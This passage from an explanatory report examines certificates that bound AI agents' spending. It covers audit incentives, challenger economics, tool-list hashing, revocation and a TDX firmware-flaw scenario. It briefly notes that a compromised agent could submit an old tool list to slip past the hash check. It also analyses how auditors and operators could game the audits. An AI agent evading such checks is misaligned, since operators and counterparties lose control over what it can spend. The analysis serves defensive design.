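An operator that wants to continue needs a new certificate, and the renewal audit starts around day 75. According to Bound's *Auditor Economics*, this audit re-examines only the components that have changed. An auditor who relies on the operator's list of changes could miss a change the operator left out.

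Bound's *Governance* describes the expiry limits and stake percentages as recommendations, and each counterparty decides which version to follow. The counterparty's software should therefore check a certificate's dates instead of assuming that the registry has rejected any certificate with too long a term.

A challenger must post a bond of at least 200 USDC, which the protocol destroys if the challenge fails. According to Bound's *Challenger Economics*, a smart contract automatically decides whether the reserve has fallen below the stated amount, while an expert panel decides whether a layer has a vulnerability. A complaint that the audit's methods were inadequate has no financial effect.

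If a challenge succeeds, the registry marks the certificate as revoked and the operator gets the whole audit fee back. The challenger receives 30% of the auditor's forfeited stake, and 50% goes to a pool for verifiers, Bound's term for counterparties that check certificates. The protocol destroys the other 20%.

### Whether a $1,500 stake is enough

In Bound's sample certificate, the auditor staked $1,500, or 3% of the $50,000 bound. A successful challenge would pay the challenger $450 and the verifiers $750, and destroy the remaining $300. A supplier that lost $50,000 would recover 1.5% of its loss even if it received the verifiers' entire $750, so the stake is useful only as a deterrent.

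Let G be what an auditor saves by skipping work, p the chance of a successful challenge, S the stake, F the fee in escrow, and R the value of the future business that a scandal would cost. Skipping work doesn't pay if

p × (S + F + R) > G.

Suppose the fee is $10,000, a superficial audit saves $8,000, and the chance of a successful challenge is 20%. If the auditor loses no future business, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $11,500 = $2,300, so cheating is profitable. It becomes unprofitable only if a successful challenge would also cost the auditor more than $28,500 in future business.

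Bound's estimate also depends mainly on reputation. It assumes that a dishonest auditor gains $2.5 million from superficial audits and loses about $1.2 million in stakes and at least $7 million in reputation. Without the loss of reputation, the auditor would come out about $1.3 million ahead. An established firm has a reputation to protect, but a newcomer who gets caught can start again under another blockchain address. Bound makes the same objection to relying on agents' reputations.

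Challengers have little reason to examine small certificates. With a $450 reward and a $200 bond, a challenger needs about a 31% chance of success to break even, without counting the work involved. Bound puts the cost of a professional monitoring service at $50,000 to $100,000 a year and expects it to win 5 to 15 challenges. At $450 each, the service would need to win at least 112 a year to cover its costs. Bound's revenue forecast works out at $15,000 to $20,000 per successful challenge, which requires stakes of at least $50,000. Someone who finds a flaw in a contract holding $2 million could steal the money instead of reporting the flaw for $450.

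The operator pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the operator. Under Bound's *Money Flows*, the fee stays in escrow until the challenge period ends, so the auditor can't collect it and disappear. But the operator gets the fee back if a challenge succeeds, so it could weaken its own controls after the audit and have an accomplice challenge the certificate. Bound's *Game Theory* argues that destroying 20% of the stake makes this unprofitable, but the stake belongs to the auditor. The operator would still recover its fee and the accomplice would get $450, unless the panel excused auditors for changes made after they signed. The same page mentions a bond that a dishonest operator would lose, but neither the published life cycle nor the contracts on the test network include one.

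One remedy is to stop operators from choosing and paying their auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories in Gujarat, India, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the standard. A certificate registry could similarly collect fees and assign auditors, but somebody would have to run the fund.

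### Invalidating a certificate when the agent changes

Software could also detect some changes without waiting for an auditor. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working as soon as the agent's tools change. The certificate contains a hash of the list of tools, with each tool's name, version, permissions and a hash of its code:

H = SHA-256(the sorted list of tools).

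Whenever the agent asks to use a credential, a verifier hashes the current list and refuses access unless the result equals the H in the certificate. If someone adds a web browser to an agent certified only for writing and testing code, the hashes no longer match, and a person or organization has to authorize a new certificate. Conversations and stored memories don't affect the hash, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

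The check is fast. On a laptop-class processor, hashing a list of ten tools took 5 microseconds, and verifying the certificate's signatures took about 97. A version that hides the tool list from the verifier took 13.8 milliseconds. Zhou also tested the system with five agents making real calls to Claude models. The system, including a signed log of every interaction, added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute task. It detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs. Zhou designed the attacks to cover the system's requirements, so an outside attacker might find one it doesn't detect.

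For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. A tool that runs arbitrary commands also keeps the same hash whatever the agent does with it. The current list has to come from a gateway that the agent can't alter, or a compromised agent could submit the old one.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Each operation takes less than 100 microseconds, but the estimate leaves out the time people spend approving them. To reduce the work, the paper suggests certifying a range of versions, so that an update within the range wouldn't invalidate the certificate.

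For the company's spending cap, a change of tools matters less than a change to the controls. The containment bound already assumes that the agent behaves as badly as it can, so giving it a new browser doesn't raise the bound if a sound contract enforces the cap. The same method would be more useful if applied to the contract's code, the signer's measurement, the HSM's policy and the list of people who can change them. A counterparty could then recompute the parts it can see and refuse the certificate if any had changed.

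### Revocation and short lifetimes

Unless a challenge succeeds, only the operator can revoke a certificate, and an operator hiding a problem has no reason to revoke it. An auditor who discovers its own mistake can't withdraw its signature, and publicizing the mistake invites a challenge that would cost it the stake and the fee. The protocol could let auditors withdraw their signatures promptly without a penalty.

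The rule for web certificates is better, because the company that issued a certificate must revoke it within 24 hours of learning that someone has stolen the website's key. But browsers have often failed to detect revocations. For years, many checked with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid but accepted it if they got no reply, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check. The check also revealed to the issuer which site the person was visiting. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its service for these checks in 2025, and some browsers now download compressed lists of revoked certificates instead.

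People also fail to revoke certificates. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw, in software that many web servers used, let attackers steal the servers' keys. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that most of the vulnerable certificates they studied had not been replaced weeks later. Of the sites that did get new certificates, 60% hadn't revoked the old ones.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a certificate that is no longer true, even if nobody revokes it. The maximum lifetime for web certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt also issues certificates that last about six days.

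A blockchain registry makes revocation easier to see, and a counterparty can refuse to deal if its revocation check gets no answer. Short lifetimes are harder to adopt from web certificates, because software can renew a web certificate in seconds but a containment audit takes people about a week. An operator could arrange an audit every 60 days and have an outside firm sign a daily statement that the contract's code, the signer's attestation and the reserve are unchanged. If a day's statement were missing, counterparties would stop relying on the certificate.

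### A flaw in a shared processor line

On February 10, 2026, Intel disclosed flaws in the firmware that isolates TDX machines, affecting every TDX-capable processor family on its list. Suppose that 1,000 companies had certificates that day for $50,000 caps that depended on TDX signers, and that the flaws let a host copy the payment key.

Some operators would have known before the public did. After a later set of TDX flaws, Flashbots told users in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had applied fixes to affected systems before the disclosure and would soon update BuilderNet's hosts. But Bound's protocol doesn't require operators to publish such notices, so a supplier would have to follow Intel's advisories or the news.

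The supplier would then have to find out which customers were affected. Intel's advisories identify processors by product line and a code such as A06D1, but Bound's certificate has no field for the processor, so nobody could search the registry by processor. The supplier would instead have to request a fresh attestation from each customer's signer, because the Intel certificate that comes with an attestation identifies the type of platform.

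Even a fresh attestation could mislead the supplier. A verifier checks whether a machine's firmware is current against reference data downloaded from Intel. Intel released new data on the day of the disclosure, but by default its service supplies the older data for another 12 months. The delay gives cloud providers time to update their machines, but Fortanix, a security company, warned that a provider could use it to postpone fixes for a year without its customers noticing. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that verifiers can request the newest data or the data for a particular update. Intel advises that customers may have to accept outdated firmware within defined limits.

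| What would stop the supplier from accepting an unpatched signer | Date |
|---|---|
| The supplier requests Intel's newest data | February 10, 2026 |
| A 30-day certificate issued on the day of the disclosure expires | March 12, 2026 |
| A 60-day certificate issued that day expires | April 11, 2026 |
| A 90-day certificate issued that day expires | May 11, 2026 |
| Intel's default data catches up | February 10, 2027 |

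Expiry helps only if the next auditor uses the newest data. An auditor who used the default could certify the same unpatched machine several more times before February 2027.

For faster withdrawal, 1,000 operators would have to revoke their own certificates. A challenger could instead contest them all, but would need at least $200,000 in bonds, and a panel would have to hear the cases and decide whether to punish auditors for a flaw nobody had told them about. Bound prescribes penalties for false claims and negligent omissions, but an auditor who checked the signer properly in January committed neither.

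Meanwhile, the supplier should calculate its exposure as if the signer had no cap. If a smart contract also enforces the $50,000 limit, the bound doesn't change, but if only the signer enforces it, the company could lose the whole $2 million in its account. The supplier could ask for payment in advance until the company fixes the signer and proves the fix with an attestation checked against the newest data.

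The fix doesn't help if someone has already copied the payment key. The company should therefore create a new key in the updated signer and move its money to a new account. The supplier should check that the new attestation covers that account.

Intel can revoke an attestation key that an attacker has extracted from a processor. It did this after the TEE.fail researchers put a program online that signed false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel warned that verifiers using a revocation list from before November 9, 2025 would still accept those attestations. Intel can't revoke a stolen key it doesn't know about, and there is no firmware fix for a physical attack such as De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop. In that case, the supplier needs evidence that the machine is in a data center the supplier trusts, or a cap that doesn't depend on the processor.
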